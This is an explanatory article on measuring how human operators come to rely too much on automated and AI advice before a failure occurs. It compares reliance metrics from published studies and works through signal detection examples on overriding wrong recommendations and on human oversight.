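# Measuring how operators' reliance on automated advice changes before a failure

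## Operators, automated advice and the problem of measuring before a failure

Automated advice is any machine output that a person may use to make a decision but is free to reject. Examples include a spell-checker's underline, a bedside monitor's alarm when a patient's pulse drops, and a language model's draft of a diagnosis or a block of code. The operator is the person who decides what to do with the advice, and the aid is the machine that gives it. The operator follows the advice when she acts on it, and overrides it when she rejects or changes it.

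Most automated aids in daily use are right most of the time, and people tend to check an aid less as it keeps being right. This change may have no visible effect until the advice is wrong, when the consequences can be serious. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mentions harms that range from false legal accusations to death. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. It is much harder to find out beforehand who would fail to check the advice than to see afterwards that nobody did.

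An operator with an automated aid can reach a decision through the raw data or through the aid, and checking means using the raw data as well as the aid. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe the typical situation for an aid that gives warnings. The operator has the raw data in front of her, such as a patient's pulse and blood pressure, the positions of two vehicles, or the text of a document. The data may contain cues, such as a dangerous combination of vital signs, and she has to find them, judge whether they point to a real problem, and respond if they do. The aid directs her to some of the cues. In breast cancer screening, for instance, software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray image, and a clinician decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

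### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a factory inspector receives 1,000 recommendations a month from an automated aid, each to release a part or hold it back, and 50 of them are wrong. In one month, she overrides 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of the 950 right ones.

| | Inspector follows | Inspector overrides |
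|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (950) | 931 correct decisions | 19 needless overrides |
| Advice is wrong (50) | 10 missed errors | 40 caught errors |

The aid's error rate is the share of its advice that is wrong, which this month is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The inspector's catch rate is the share of wrong advice that she overrides, 40 in 50, or 80%. Her needless override rate is the share of right advice that she overrides, 19 in 950, or 2%. She makes 29 wrong decisions in total (10 missed errors and 19 needless overrides), compared with the 50 she would have made by accepting all the advice.

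Both of the inspector's rates matter, because we can learn very little from the number of overrides alone. A colleague who also overrides 59 recommendations a month, but picks them at random, will on average override 3 wrong ones and 56 right ones. He ends up with about 103 wrong decisions, twice as many as if he had accepted every recommendation.

The table assumes that all advice is plainly right or wrong, and that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. These assumptions hold for a choice between releasing a part and holding it back, but less well for advice from language models. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model's answer can be partly correct, or can concern a matter, such as a career choice, that has no benchmark for correctness. An operator can also reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

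### Misuse, disuse and two kinds of error

Missed errors and needless overrides are single events. For the habits behind them, the usual terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in a paper of 1997 distinguished several ways in which people and automation fail each other. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. A driver who follows the navigation system down a road that a sign marks as closed is misusing it. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when a householder takes the battery out of the smoke alarm because it goes off whenever someone makes toast. (Parasuraman and Riley add abuse, by which they mean that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.)

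Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace it commonly to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they trade false alarms against misses. For example, an alarm might detect 99% of real faults and go off falsely in only 1% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is a real fault, then in 100,000 cases the alarm detects 99 of the 100 faults but also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, so an operator who has learned this from experience has some reason to respond slowly, but she will also respond slowly to the genuine alarms.

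Competing definitions disagree about how much reliance is too much, but it is fairly settled that overreliance is a behaviour, while trust is a feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance this way, giving the example of accepting a model's code with a security hole in it, and they observe that it depends on more than trust, including the wish to save time or reduce workload. An operator who distrusts her aid may still follow it at the end of a long shift. Asking operators how much they trust the aid is therefore, at best, an indirect way of finding out what they will do.

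A second pair of terms describes the errors themselves. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied automated aids with NASA, defines them in a report to the agency (Skitka, in *Automation*). An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, if a writer types "form" for "from", a spell-checker marks nothing, since "form" is a word. A writer who relies on the spell-checker and sends the letter with the mistake in it has made an omission error. If the spell-checker suggests a "correction" to an unusual surname and the writer accepts it, although the right spelling is on the letter she is answering, she has made a commission error.

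In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer divides operators' responses to alarms and warnings into compliance, which is acting when the aid alerts, and reliance, which is not acting when the aid is silent. Both terms apply whether or not the response is a mistake. A driver backing into a parking space complies with the sensor when she brakes at the beep, and relies on it when she keeps rolling because she hears no beep. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance leads to errors of commission, and undue reliance leads to errors of omission.

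"Reliance" therefore has a general sense, which is following advice, and a narrow sense that applies to alarms. In the narrow sense, as Alberdi and colleagues explain it, the operator must refrain from acting because the aid is silent, and not merely happen to do nothing while it is silent. A driver who keeps rolling because she has looked over her shoulder and seen an empty space is not relying on the alarm in this sense, but to someone watching from outside the car, she looks the same as a driver who is.

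### Automation bias and complacency

The literature offers two main explanations for why operators follow wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A harmless example is checking only a weather app, and not the sky, before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires. For example, a hospital may require nurses to take a patient's pulse by hand every hour, but a nurse does it only every three hours once there is a monitor at the bedside. Researchers have mostly treated the two separately, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that tries to combine them in a single model based on attention.

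"Complacency" is the more contested of the two words. Alberdi and colleagues find no general agreement on what it is or how best to measure it. They also object that both "complacency" and "over-reliance" suggest the operator is at fault. They cite Moray, who argues that the problem often lies in the characteristics of the tool, and Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to free their attention for other tasks. The objection matters in practice because an organisation that blames complacency will tend to prescribe training, which does not address every cause of the behaviour.

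The definition with a stated standard answers part of this objection. It requires someone to say in advance how often the operator should check, and then to compare that with how often she does. Whether the standard is sensible and whether she has time to meet it are then questions about the organisation as much as about her. Without such a standard, people who use the word after an accident are doing little more than expressing disapproval.

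### Why the record looks the same

In a factory, one inspector examines every part before she decides, while another stopped looking months ago and simply accepts the automated aid's recommendation. As long as the aid is right, their records are identical, because a competent examination leads to the decision the aid recommended. The difference appears only when the aid wrongly recommends releasing a cracked part, which the first inspector holds back and the second releases, and by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

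In practice, when the advice is right, the attentive inspector's decisions differ from her inattentive colleague's only when she overrides it by mistake. With a needless override rate of 2%, she wrongly overrides 19 right recommendations a month, while her colleague wrongly overrides none. This difference shrinks as she gets better at her job. A supervisor who judged the two by their decisions during such a period would prefer the inattentive inspector.

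Counting overrides over a whole month would help the supervisor somewhat. If he knew that about 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, he would have good reason to worry about an inspector who overrode none. But he could know that figure only if somebody had first established the true condition of a large number of parts. The colleague who overrides 59 at random would also pass this test easily. The count becomes less useful as the aid improves. If one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong, an inspector who handles 1,000 a month meets an error about once in ten months, and a whole quarter may pass with no difference between the two records.

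Alberdi and colleagues note that researchers generally assess the use of automation either by how often operators use the device or by how likely they are to detect its failures. The first measure is available on any working day, but it cannot distinguish the two inspectors, who each "use" the aid a thousand times. The second distinguishes them clearly, but only once there are failures to detect.

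Records of past accidents cannot show what share of errors operators catch, because an error caught in time seldom becomes an incident, so the total number of errors is unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database for overreliance, and counted a report only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents has risen as AI has spread, and they have made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the past decade. This is decent evidence that overreliance is a real problem, though it depends on labels from AI models.

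The same accepted error can arise in different ways. The inspector may not have examined the part. Alberdi and colleagues call this reduced search and stress that it need not involve any faith in the aid. An aid tuned to miss very little usually produces more false prompts, and dealing with them leaves the operator without enough time to search the rest. Or the inspector may have examined the part and failed to see the crack, because it was faint or because she has lost the skill. Or she may have seen something doubtful and let it pass. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that an operator with an aid may raise her threshold, so that she lets a borderline sign pass when the aid has not flagged it, though she would once have acted on it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between an operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity)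 and the amount of evidence she needs before she overrides it (the criterion).

Each of these calls for a different remedy. More training in recognising cracks won't help an inspector who no longer looks at the parts, and requiring her to open every image won't help if she sees the crack but does not want to contradict the machine. The problem is harder when the inputs and status displays look normal and only the advice is wrong, because then only her own examination would make her suspicious. Before the aid fails, we would want to know whether the inspector still looks, whether she can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one when she does, and whether she will act on what she sees.

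## What counts as relying too much

An operator relies too much when she follows advice more than the situation warrants, and researchers disagree about what does warrant it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found no settled measure. The choice matters, because the same operator with the same record can be badly over-reliant under one definition and blameless under another. Three cases bring out the differences:

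- An aid is right 99 times in 100. The operator, who would be right only half the time alone, follows it every time and misses its one error.
- An operator overrides at random, without looking at anything, and one of the recommendations he overrides happens to be wrong.
- An aid wrongly recommends releasing a cracked part, and the inspector follows it. The crack is too fine for her to see, so she would have released the part without the aid as well.

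### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = decisions that match the aid's advice ÷ all decisions

The attentive inspector in the earlier example and her colleague who overrode recommendations at random both have an agreement rate of 94.1%, because each overrode 59 recommendations in 1,000. The rate also rises whenever the operator and the aid reach the same answer independently, so a competent operator with a good aid will score high even if she never reads the advice.

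To remove these coincidences, many experimenters ask the operator for an answer before they show her the advice, and then let her revise it. They can then count only the cases in which the two differed:

switch rate = answers changed to match the aid ÷ answers that first differed from the aid's

The weight of advice measures the degree of reliance for numerical estimates. It is the distance the operator moves from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If she first values a house at £200,000, the aid's estimate is £300,000 and she settles on £250,000, the weight is 0.5.

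None of these measures reflects whether the advice was right. An operator who always switches to the aid's advice has a switch rate of 100%, whether the aid is nearly perfect or always wrong. The rates describe how much someone relies on an aid, but judging whether that is too much requires a further standard.

### Following wrong advice

The commonest standard is the correctness of the advice:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

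This is one minus the catch rate. It is 20% for the attentive inspector and 94% for her colleague, who catches an average of 3 errors in 50.

Studies that report "over-reliance" may measure different things. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists several versions, including the ratio of wrong advice followed to wrong advice not followed. By that ratio, the attentive inspector scores 25% (10 to 40) instead of 20%. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their text as agreeing with incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix divides the number of right first answers that the operator changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements.

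The share of wrong advice followed gives odd results in all three hard cases. The operator with the nearly perfect aid followed the only wrong recommendation she received, so she scores 100%, the worst possible result, even though following every recommendation got her 99 decisions right instead of about 50. The random overrider scores 0% if the error he happened to catch is the only one in the test. The inspector who could not have seen the crack counts as over-reliant, although the aid did not change what she did.

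A longer test would let us identify the operator who overrides at random, provided that it also recorded how he responds to correct advice. He overrides about 6% of the wrong recommendations and the same share of the right ones, as we should expect from someone who cannot tell them apart.

### The operator's first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that a count of right and wrong advice followed does not distinguish an operator whom the aid talked into a mistake from one who would have made it anyway. They therefore record the first answer and set aside every case in which it already matched the advice. From the rest they calculate two rates:

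relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1. An ideal operator would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of an aid's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

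The invisible crack is no longer counted, because the inspector and the aid agreed from the start. Suppose that the operator with the nearly perfect aid first answered correctly on the one case the aid got wrong. She then scores 1 for relative AI reliance (50 corrected out of 50) and 0 for relative self-reliance (none kept out of one). The zero is weak evidence of relying too much, because it is based on a single decision.

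The two rates need to be read together. An operator who switches to the aid's advice in a random 30% of disagreements will, on average, score 0.3 for relative AI reliance and 0.7 for relative self-reliance. Random switching at any rate gives an average sum of 1, so only a sum above 1 is evidence that an operator can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure by asking 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an aid's verdict. The aid was 86% accurate overall, but the experimenters chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. When participants who saw only the verdict disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer in 30% of cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 72% of cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched almost as often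 when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right, which is close to what people would do if they could not tell the difference and simply preferred their own answers. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the aid did somewhat better, switching in 39% of cases when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. The rise in relative AI reliance was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

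Schemmer and colleagues also propose that reliance is appropriate if the operator and aid together perform better than either would alone. The operator with the nearly perfect aid does not meet this standard, because she performs only as well as the aid alone. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier view, from Wang and colleagues in 2008, that always relying on automation is appropriate if it is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. Her reliance would be appropriate under that view.

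### What the operator would have done alone

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance solely by comparison with unaided performance. People are over-reliant when "they attempt to follow AI-generated advice for a problem" that "they would solve ...". Following advice that is about as good as one's own answer therefore does not count as over-reliance. This definition underlies the paper's proposal to test operators with planted errors. An organisation must first decide what "more effectively" means, since an answer that takes a minute and is usually right may be better or worse than one that takes an hour and is nearly always right.

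Under this definition, the inspector who could not have seen the crack is not over-reliant, which seems correct. The operator with the nearly perfect aid is harder to classify. She was over-reliant on the single problem where the aid was wrong, because she would have done better alone, but she would have done far worse alone on problems of that kind in general. Hunter and colleagues apply the definition to particular pieces of advice, so they would count her as over-reliant.

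Once an operator has seen the advice, nobody can observe what she would have done without it. Her recorded first answer is one estimate of that. Hunter and colleagues suggest another, a trial in which at least about 150 medical students answer questions with or without an aid. This could show which questions students get right more often when they work alone, but not whether a particular student would have got a particular question right without the aid.

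When the standard is the operator's unaided ability, operators can also appear less over-reliant as their skill declines. Suppose an inspector could once see fine cracks but no longer can after two years of accepting the aid's recommendations. She would not do better alone, so following wrong advice no longer counts as over-reliance. An employer could avoid this by testing her unaided skill before introducing the aid and keeping that result as the standard.

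### How often to follow, and when

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) judge the operator by what she could have known when she decided. They point out a contradiction in the usual approach. When a person does better with an aid than alone, but worse than the aid alone, she seems to have followed it too little. Yet researchers who count the wrong advice people accept often find that most of the loss came from following it too much.

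Their reliance level is the probability that the operator chooses the aid's recommendation when it differs from her own, which is the same as the switch rate. They add a standard for judging it, the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely the aid and the human are to be right in each kind of case, and always chooses the better option on that basis. An operator over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's.

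Suppose an inspector and her aid disagree about 100 parts. Sixty have a matt surface, and the aid is right about 90% of them. Forty are shiny, and glare causes errors, so the aid is right about only 20%. Always following the aid gives 62 correct decisions, and never following it gives 38. The ideal decision-maker follows it on every matt part and no shiny one, and gets 86 right. The ideal reliance level is therefore 60%, and choosing case by case can give at most 86 − 62 = 24 more correct decisions than always following the aid.

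The inspector follows the aid on 50 matt parts and 20 shiny ones. Her reliance level is 70%, so she over-relies, and she gets 66 right. To find out why she falls short of 86, Guo and colleagues would ask how well she could have done while still following the aid 70 times. The best choice is all 60 matt parts and 10 shiny ones, which gives 80. This splits her shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (ideal score − best score at her reliance level) ÷ possible gain = (86 − 80) ÷ 24 = 25%

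discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − actual score) ÷ possible gain = (80 − 66) ÷ 24 = 58%

She over-relies on the aid, but most of her loss comes from following it on the wrong parts. She would gain little from being told to trust it less, but might gain a lot from being told about the glare.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the aid's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. Participants followed the aid more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little compared with following it on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan, the aid was so much better than the participants that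 even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Researchers can learn little from such an experiment about when people should override the aid.

The framework needs a lot of data. If every case is a different text, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results can memorize the answers, which makes real people look worse than they should. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark from groups of similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold.

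The table sets out how each definition treats the three hard cases.

| Definition | Aid right 99% of the time, one error missed | Random override catches an error | Could not have done better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100%, with no standard to judge it by | Slightly below 100% | Counts as agreement |
| Switch rate | 100%, with no standard to judge it by | Counts as not switching, if his first answer differed | Left out |
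| Share of wrong advice followed | Over-reliant | Not over-reliant | Over-reliant |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Perfect AI reliance, zero self-reliance | Correct self-reliance, if his first answer was right | Left out |
| Hunter and colleagues | Over-reliant on that problem | Not over-reliant | Not over-reliant |
| Guo and colleagues | Not over-reliant, if nothing marked out the error | Discrimination loss, over many decisions | Left out |

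In the last row, if nothing distinguished the aid's one error from the 50 other disagreements, the operator could have avoided it only by overriding the aid all 51 times, which would have added 50 mistakes. That would be worth doing only if missing an error were more than 50 times as bad as a needless override. If there was a visible sign of the error, the ideal decision-maker would have overridden that one recommendation and got all 100 decisions right. In that case the operator over-relies, and her shortfall of one decision is entirely reliance loss, because following the aid every time gets at most 99 right.

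Measures that use a first answer may underestimate how much an operator relies on advice at work if she normally sees the advice first. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide before they saw the advice, which Ashktorab and colleagues note is a known way of reducing over-reliance. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, found that people who saw the aid's prediction only after making their own about whether a defendant would be re-arrested came closer to the ideal reliance level than people who saw it at once.

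These definitions also don't fit an operator who follows only part of the advice. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people write customer-support answers with a language model, and some added the model's text to their own correct answer even when the two conflicted. It is hard to say whether they followed the advice or overrode it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's wording remains in the final text, which shows how much people relied on the model but not whether they relied on it too much.

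### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

The definitions so far concern decisions about advice, but a similar problem arises with checking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, have objected to much of the discussion of complacency. They argue that a missed failure does not prove that the operator was complacent, because even an ideal checking schedule misses some failures.

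Suppose a control-room operator has many duties, and the best use of her time is to check a certain gauge every 30 minutes. A fault shows on the gauge for 10 minutes and can begin at any moment. If she keeps exactly to that schedule, she will still miss two faults in three, while a colleague who checks once an hour will miss five in six. A missed fault is therefore only slightly more likely to have happened on the colleague's shift, and an investigator who calls whoever was on duty complacent will often be blaming someone who checked the gauge as often as she should have.

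Defining complacency as checking less often than a stated standard meets this objection, provided the standard is the ideal schedule. The colleague checks half as often as he should, and a record of when he looks at the gauge will show this whether or not a fault occurs. Guo and colleagues do the same for decisions by working out the best rule and comparing people with it. This is a large advantage over counting misses when measuring reliance before a failure.

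The ideal level of reliance is hard to determine because it depends on how often the aid fails, how long a fault stays visible, how serious a missed fault would be, and what else the operator could be doing. For a new aid, the failure rate may be unknown. An organisation can still set a standard by judgement and measure departures from it, but this only measures compliance with the organisation's own rule, which may be a bad one.

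### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour, and an operator may follow an aid that she distrusts. Asking operators how far they trust the aid would be much easier than measuring their reliance on it, but trust is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as the expectation that someone or something will help us reach our goals when we are uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI."

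How much people say they rely on advice is related to how often they follow it, but not closely enough for one measure to replace the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's recommendations. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was nearly the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), but relative AI reliance differed by nine percentage points, an effect that a researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed.

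A questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow an aid would still miss most of what we want to know. Two inspectors might each follow the aid on 70 of the 100 disputed parts and give it the same trust rating, yet one could get 80 decisions right and the other 66 because they followed different recommendations. A question about the aid as a whole cannot measure that difference.

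## Signal detection measures of when people override advice

Suppose an inspector used to catch 35 out of 50 wrong recommendations and now catches 20. With signal detection theory, we can use her catch rate and how often she overrides correct advice to estimate whether she has become worse at recognising wrong advice or more reluctant to override advice.

### Evidence and criterion

Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar, and psychologists later applied it to perception. Suppose a man in the shower is listening for the telephone. The water makes noises, some of which sound a little like ringing. On average he has more evidence of a call when the phone is ringing, but an odd splash can sound more like a phone than a faint ring does. The theory assumes that he gets out whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold, called his criterion.

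If the phone is ringing and he gets out of the shower, that is a hit, and if he stays in, it is a miss. If it isn't ringing and he gets out, that is a false alarm, and if he stays in, it is a correct rejection. When he expects an important call, his hearing stays the same but he lowers his criterion, so he misses fewer calls and gets out more often when the phone isn't ringing. If he turns the water down, he can have both more hits and fewer false alarms, because rings and splashes now sound less alike.

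The usual version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) both with and without the signal, and that the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

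d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, which any spreadsheet has, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the man gets out equally often whether or not the phone is ringing. At a d′ of 3, someone with a neutral criterion (c = 0) is right about 93% of the time. A positive c means the man needs more evidence before he acts than someone with a neutral criterion would.

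### The signal can be a defect or an error by the aid

Researchers apply signal detection theory to automated aids in two ways. In the first, the signal is an event in the world, such as a crack, and the response is to hold the part back. In the second, the signal is an error by the aid, and the response is to override it. The same action can therefore have a different name in each approach, as the four ways an inspector can override a recommendation illustrate.

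| What the inspector overrides | If the signal is a crack | If the signal is an error by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice to release a cracked part | Hit | Hit |
| Wrong advice to hold back a sound part | Correct rejection | Hit |
| Right advice to hold back a cracked part | Miss | False alarm |
| Right advice to release a sound part | False alarm | False alarm |

The meaning of the criterion also depends on the signal. A low criterion means that the inspector readily holds parts back if the signal is a crack, but that she readily overrides the aid if the signal is an error in its advice. Holding a part back may or may not be what the aid recommended. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations lowered people's criterion without a significant difference in accuracy or d′. The signal in that study was a theme in a word puzzle, so the result does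 not mean that people overrode the AI more readily.

The second version measures more directly how people treat advice. In it, H is the catch rate and F is the needless override rate. The attentive inspector from the earlier example, who overrode 40 of 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of 950 right ones, has a d′ of 2.90. Her colleague, who overrode the same number of recommendations at random, has the same agreement rate but a d′ of 0.

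### An inspector in months 1 and 8

Another inspector receives 1,000 recommendations a month from an aid with the same 5% error rate. The first two columns below give her results for two months. The third shows a hypothetical month 8 in which she catches just as few errors, but because she has become worse at recognising them.

| | Month 1 | Month 8 | Month 8 with a loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
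| Wrong advice overridden, of 50 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Right advice overridden, of 950 | 95 | 19 | 95 |
| Catch rate (H) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Needless override rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| c | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Correct decisions | 89.0% | 95.1% | 87.5% |

For month 1, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. By month 8 her d′ has hardly changed, so on this model she can tell wrong advice from right about as well as before, but her criterion, c, has tripled. She misses twice as many errors (30 instead of 15) but makes 76 fewer needless overrides, so her accuracy rises by six percentage points, and a manager who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement.

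If her sensitivity really falls, she overrides right advice exactly as often as in month 1 but catches fewer errors, so her accuracy falls. Her c also rises, from 0.38 to 0.77, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which moves when the averages come closer together. A higher c is therefore clear evidence of greater reluctance to override only if d′ has stayed about the same.

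### How much evidence an override should require

Whether the inspector's new criterion is a problem depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. We can find the best criterion by asking when an override is worth making.

Let x be the amount of evidence that a recommendation is wrong, with zero at the midpoint between the two curves. For normal curves of equal width, evidence of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from wrong advice as from right advice. The odds that the advice is wrong are therefore e^(d′x) multiplied by the odds before she looked. She should override if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, exceed the cost of a needless override. Rearranging gives

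override if e^(d′x) > β

β = (share of advice that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error)

and, after taking logarithms, the best criterion is

c* = ln β / d′

At a 5% error rate, the odds that advice is right are 19 to 1. If missing an error is as bad as overriding needlessly, β is 19, and with a d′ of 1.8 the best criterion is 1.64. By this standard, the inspector overrode far too readily in month 1 and still a little too readily in month 8. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override, β is 1.9 and the best criterion is 0.36, almost exactly where she was in month 1, so her shift by month 8 was a mistake. In month 8 she missed 15 more errors but made 76 fewer needless overrides, so the two months are equally good if a missed error is about five times as bad as a needless override.

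The criterion that maximizes accuracy can leave most errors uncaught. At a c of 1.64, the inspector would catch only about 12 of the 50 errors and get 95.6% of her decisions right, compared with 95.0% if she accepted everything. If the aid improved until only 1% of its advice was wrong, and missed errors and needless overrides were equally bad, the best criterion would rise to 2.55 and she would catch about one error in twenty. An operator who overrides less as her aid gets better may therefore be responding correctly. If a missed error were instead 100 times as bad as a needless override, the best criterion at a 5% error rate would be −0.92. She would then catch 97% of the errors but would also override about half of the right advice.

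An organisation has to quantify the harm done by each of the two kinds of error before it can call an operator's criterion too high. The operator can hardly set the best criterion if nobody has told her how often the aid is wrong.

### Human oversight as error detection

Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight is effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, and that this depends on people reliably detecting the system's errors. They propose using signal detection theory to study this. Sensitivity is how well the overseer detects errors, and response bias is the overseer's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system or the person may affect either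 one.

They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Sorting outputs into signals and non-signals therefore requires a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a well-qualified woman. If fairness means treating equally qualified applicants alike, an overseer might detect the error by comparing her application with a man's. If it means selecting equal proportions of men and women, the overseer can't detect the error from one application. Two overseers who use different standards might disagree about half the cases even if neither is bad at detecting errors.

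Langer and colleagues' proposal is useful because it makes clear that a button for rejecting outputs is not enough to give a person oversight. If her d′ is zero, she rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate. But their argument is conceptual and does not show how sensitive overseers are. An overseer must also respond sensibly once she has found an error, and neither d′ nor c measures whether she does.

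*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. It reversed the labels, counting following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, which leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. In terms of overrides, H is 0.80 and F is 0.66. This gives a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling wrong advice from right, and a c of about −0.63, meaning they were biased toward overriding.

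This d′ is not comparable with the inspector's 1.80 because it comes only from disagreements. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the aid, and always keeps her own answer. Over all cases, she rejects 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Among disagreements alone, she rejects all advice, right or wrong, and so shows no discrimination. The figures from disagreements measure what people can add by reconsidering once they know that the AI disagrees with them. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer these rates by comparing the groups.

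Separating d′ from c helped Berger and colleagues explain why people with an AI adviser did worse than they could have in some datasets. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have gained from accepting more advice. When the task was to judge the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's criterion was already close to neutral. They would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad to match the alternative that Berger and colleagues tested, in which a second person settles disagreements without seeing any advice.

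*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to language models rather than people. The study had five models check another model's work, giving them recommendations along with accounts of the checking behind them. As the accounts grew more detailed, the five models' pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because they rejected more of the correct work (60%, up from 39%), but d′ did not fall. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, and the models caught nearly all of the errors at every level of detail.

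### Combining one's own judgement with the aid's

An operator who examines the case herself has two sources of evidence, and a standard account of how she combines them is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. The signal here is an event in the world, and the aid gives a plain yes or no. The aid judges first. If it says yes, the operator lowers her own criterion for saying yes, and if it says no, she raises it. Her sensitivity stays the same. The hit rate of operator and aid together is then

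H = H(aid) × H(operator after "yes") + [1 − H(aid)] × H(operator after "no")

and the false-alarm rate is

F = F(aid) × F(operator after "yes") + [1 − F(aid)] × F(operator after "no")

The first term in each line covers the cases where the aid's answer is "yes", and the second covers those where it is "no". The rule for the best criterion is the same as before, except that the operator uses the odds of a signal given the aid's answer. Suppose that half of all cases contain a signal, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the aid is right 93% of the time with no bias towards either answer. After a "no", the odds against a signal are 93 to 7, so β is 13.3. An operator whose own d′ is 1.5 should set her criterion at (ln 13.3)/1.5 = 1.72 after a "no" and at −1.72 after a "yes".

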